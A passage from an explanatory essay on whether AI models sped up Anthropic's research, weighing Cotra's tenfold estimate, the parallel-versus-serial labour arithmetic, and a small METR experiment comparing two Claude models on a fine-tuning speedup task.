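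Cotra's tenfold figure depends heavily on the second step. With equal exponents and no extra computing, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires 6.25 times as much labour. If Anthropic also gave its researchers 2.5 times as much computing as its earlier trend implied, 2.5 times as much labour would be enough. Tadepalli's argument therefore reduces Cotra's estimate as well as METR's.

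Cotra also says that a tenfold gain should be pictured as each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than as ten researchers in place of one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, meaning a gain equivalent to employees doing everything faster, including thinking, writing and meetings. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

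The same tenfold gain could have come from very different numbers of AI workers. If the AI workers were as fast and able as a human researcher, each researcher would need the equivalent of about 27 of them if λ were 0.7, or about 316 if λ were 0.4. If a tenth of the work couldn't be divided among workers, no finite number would be enough. A single, much faster worker could also have produced the whole gain. We can't tell from METR's estimate of the overall acceleration which of these happened, because Anthropic's models were improving while its use of agents grew.

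The feedback loop that models of recursive improvement describe was also not yet complete at Anthropic. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. As long as people have to choose or check the most important work, adding AI researchers may not increase research effort proportionally.

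A small experiment shows how much a better model can contribute by itself. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight active working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on one task, but random assignment allows a cleaner comparison than a company's record over time. A similar experiment could give everyone the same model and the same amount of computing for experiments, and vary only the number of agents each participant may run.
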